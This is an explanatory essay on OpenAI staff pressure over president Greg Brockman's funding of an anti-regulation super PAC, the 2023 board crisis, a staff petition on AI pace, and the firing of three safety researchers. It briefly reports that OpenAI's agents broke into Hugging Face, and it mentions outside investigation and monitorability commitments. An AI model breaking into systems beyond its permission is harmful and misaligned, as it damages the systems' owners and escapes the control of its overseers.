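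On October 21, three weeks after the public learned that Brockman had stopped giving to LTF, Reuters published *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026). It reported that Brockman and five other technology executives had signed President Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement for their companies. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their AI tools don't hack into systems in unintended ways. OpenAI had a particular reason to make the second promise, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. Meanwhile LTF, which Brockman had helped fund, was spending millions to elect opponents of restrictions on AI.

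*OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, from the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, gives a fuller account of the Reuters story. LTF was trying to influence at least 48 House and Senate races. One of its candidates was Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican running for the Senate, who told a local newspaper in March that he wanted a federal law to stop states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance alleged that some industry leaders may be endorsing safety rules in public because the rules are popular, while funding super PACs to elect people who will vote against those rules.

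OpenAI repeated its June position that the gift was personal. Brockman's spokesperson declined to comment. LTF's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, didn't address the gift but said the group wanted to support politicians who would work in Congress on a strong and responsible national framework for AI.

Blaettler's charge is a little unfair to Brockman, who gave the first $25 million in September 2025, a year before he signed the accord, and had since refused to give the second. Signing a voluntary agreement also doesn't strictly contradict funding opponents of compulsory rules. Many people in business prefer voluntary commitments to laws passed by Congress, and Brockman had written on X in 2025 that supporting AI didn't mean opposing regulation, only being thoughtful about it.

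The conflict with OpenAI's own policy is more serious. By October the company was asking for a mandatory national system for regulating AI models according to their capability and risk, and had said that voluntary commitments weren't enough. A member of Congress whom Leading the Future helped elect may well vote against such a system.

The Reuters story also suggests that Brockman's June 11 message didn't solve the problem he had apologized for. Four months later LTF was still affecting how people saw OpenAI, and in November White was still describing LTF as linked to the company. Brockman did stop paying, as some employees had wanted, but those who mainly wanted people to stop associating OpenAI with LTF mostly didn't get their wish.

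### November 2023: a threat that almost everyone joined

OpenAI's staff had pressed their leaders much harder in November 2023, after the company's nonprofit board fired Altman with little warning and a vague explanation. Over the following days, about 700 employees, nearly 90% of the company, signed a letter saying they would leave unless the directors resigned, according to *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023).

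Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had announced a new AI research team for Altman to lead, and the signers threatened to join it. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who joined his company. The signers also had money at stake, because a planned deal to let employees sell their shares at a valuation of $86 billion was essentially dead once the board fired Altman.

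The board gave in within days. Altman came back as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

Brockman was on the winning side. He had gone to Microsoft, and one researcher wrote that unless "Sam and Greg" returned there would be no OpenAI left to govern. He got his job back partly because hundreds of colleagues threatened to leave. That experience may have made him take the similar warning he read in June 2026 more seriously than its 24 "agree" reactions would suggest, though this is a guess.

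In most other respects the June thread was a much weaker protest. The 2023 letter made one demand, and its signers threatened to leave if it wasn't met. Nobody in the June thread is reported to have made such a threat. The 2023 signers could also move together to a team under the leader they wanted, while an OpenAI researcher angry about LTF would have had to apply to Anthropic individually.

But the employees in June needed less pressure because they were asking for less. The directors in 2023 had to give up their seats and reverse the most important decision they had ever made, while Brockman only had to keep withholding the second $25 million. Because this saved him money, his concession is weak evidence of how much pressure he can resist.

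### The petition and the dismissals

In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition. That is more than half the number who signed the 2023 letter, but a far smaller share of the staff, because OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees then and has thousands now.

Korbak and colleagues credit their co-author Jasmine Wang with coining the term "pacing," which the petition made popular. They mention the petition only in passing and don't describe its demands or any reply from management. The name suggests that the petition concerned how fast companies should develop the most advanced AI.

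If so, the signers were in an awkward bargaining position. Moving to Anthropic made sense as a protest against LTF, but a researcher who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast gains little by joining another company in the race. The signers could still quit AI altogether or embarrass OpenAI by speaking publicly, but neither gives management an easy way to satisfy them. Slowing down would also hurt OpenAI badly if its competitors didn't do the same.

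Shortly before the midterms, Lehane said OpenAI would talk "more and more about the concept of speed limits," meaning mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him attributing the urgency to the rapidly advancing capabilities of AI models. He didn't mention the petition, though the staff may have had some influence. OpenAI had also just been through the Hugging Face break-in and expected a harsher Congress.

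OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around October 1. The company said it did so because confidential information had gone to an outside group. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council the following week to dispute this.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent organization that was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He says he followed the company's policies as they stood, at a time when OpenAI was still writing them. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which largely means keeping their written reasoning readable enough for humans to check. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for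 recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to, and she reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

These accounts come from people defending themselves, and OpenAI may have evidence it hasn't published. Their wider complaint doesn't depend on who is right about each case. They wrote that if conduct OpenAI treated as normal in September was grounds for dismissal in October, nobody there could tell what was allowed, and that colleagues had become afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety groups, and to keep Altman's September promise of ongoing, employee-like access for independent evaluators.

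The letter does not mention LTF, and no source links the dismissals to the super PAC messages. Still, the firings may discourage leaks about the next argument over an executive's politics, and the June thread became a public story only because of a leak.

### A president's money and a company's policy

Brockman's giving was in one way easier to change than OpenAI's policy. He and his wife could decide alone, without a board vote or a plan for what OpenAI would do instead, and the company lost no revenue. Changing OpenAI's policy requires agreement from more people, some of whom have commercial reasons to refuse.

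Yet a change in OpenAI's policy can achieve more than Brockman's refusal to make a second payment, which limited LTF's future funds but did not take back his first $25 million. If Congress agrees, OpenAI's support for compulsory audits or safeguards can affect what every AI company has to do. VandeHei and Allen reported that OpenAI planned to begin its new campaign in the session of Congress that opened on November 9. OpenAI's staff can check whether Lehane's team lobbies for mandatory rules, at least where the company states its position publicly. They have no similar way to check whether Brockman advises LTF's leaders, because he could do so privately and nobody would have to report it.

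During 2026, OpenAI moved toward the views of staff who wanted stricter laws, but LTF kept backing candidates who didn't want them. If the Brockmans' one-third share of LTF's receipts also applies to its remaining $20 million, nearly $7 million of that came from them, and LTF can spend it in 2028 without asking them or anyone at OpenAI.
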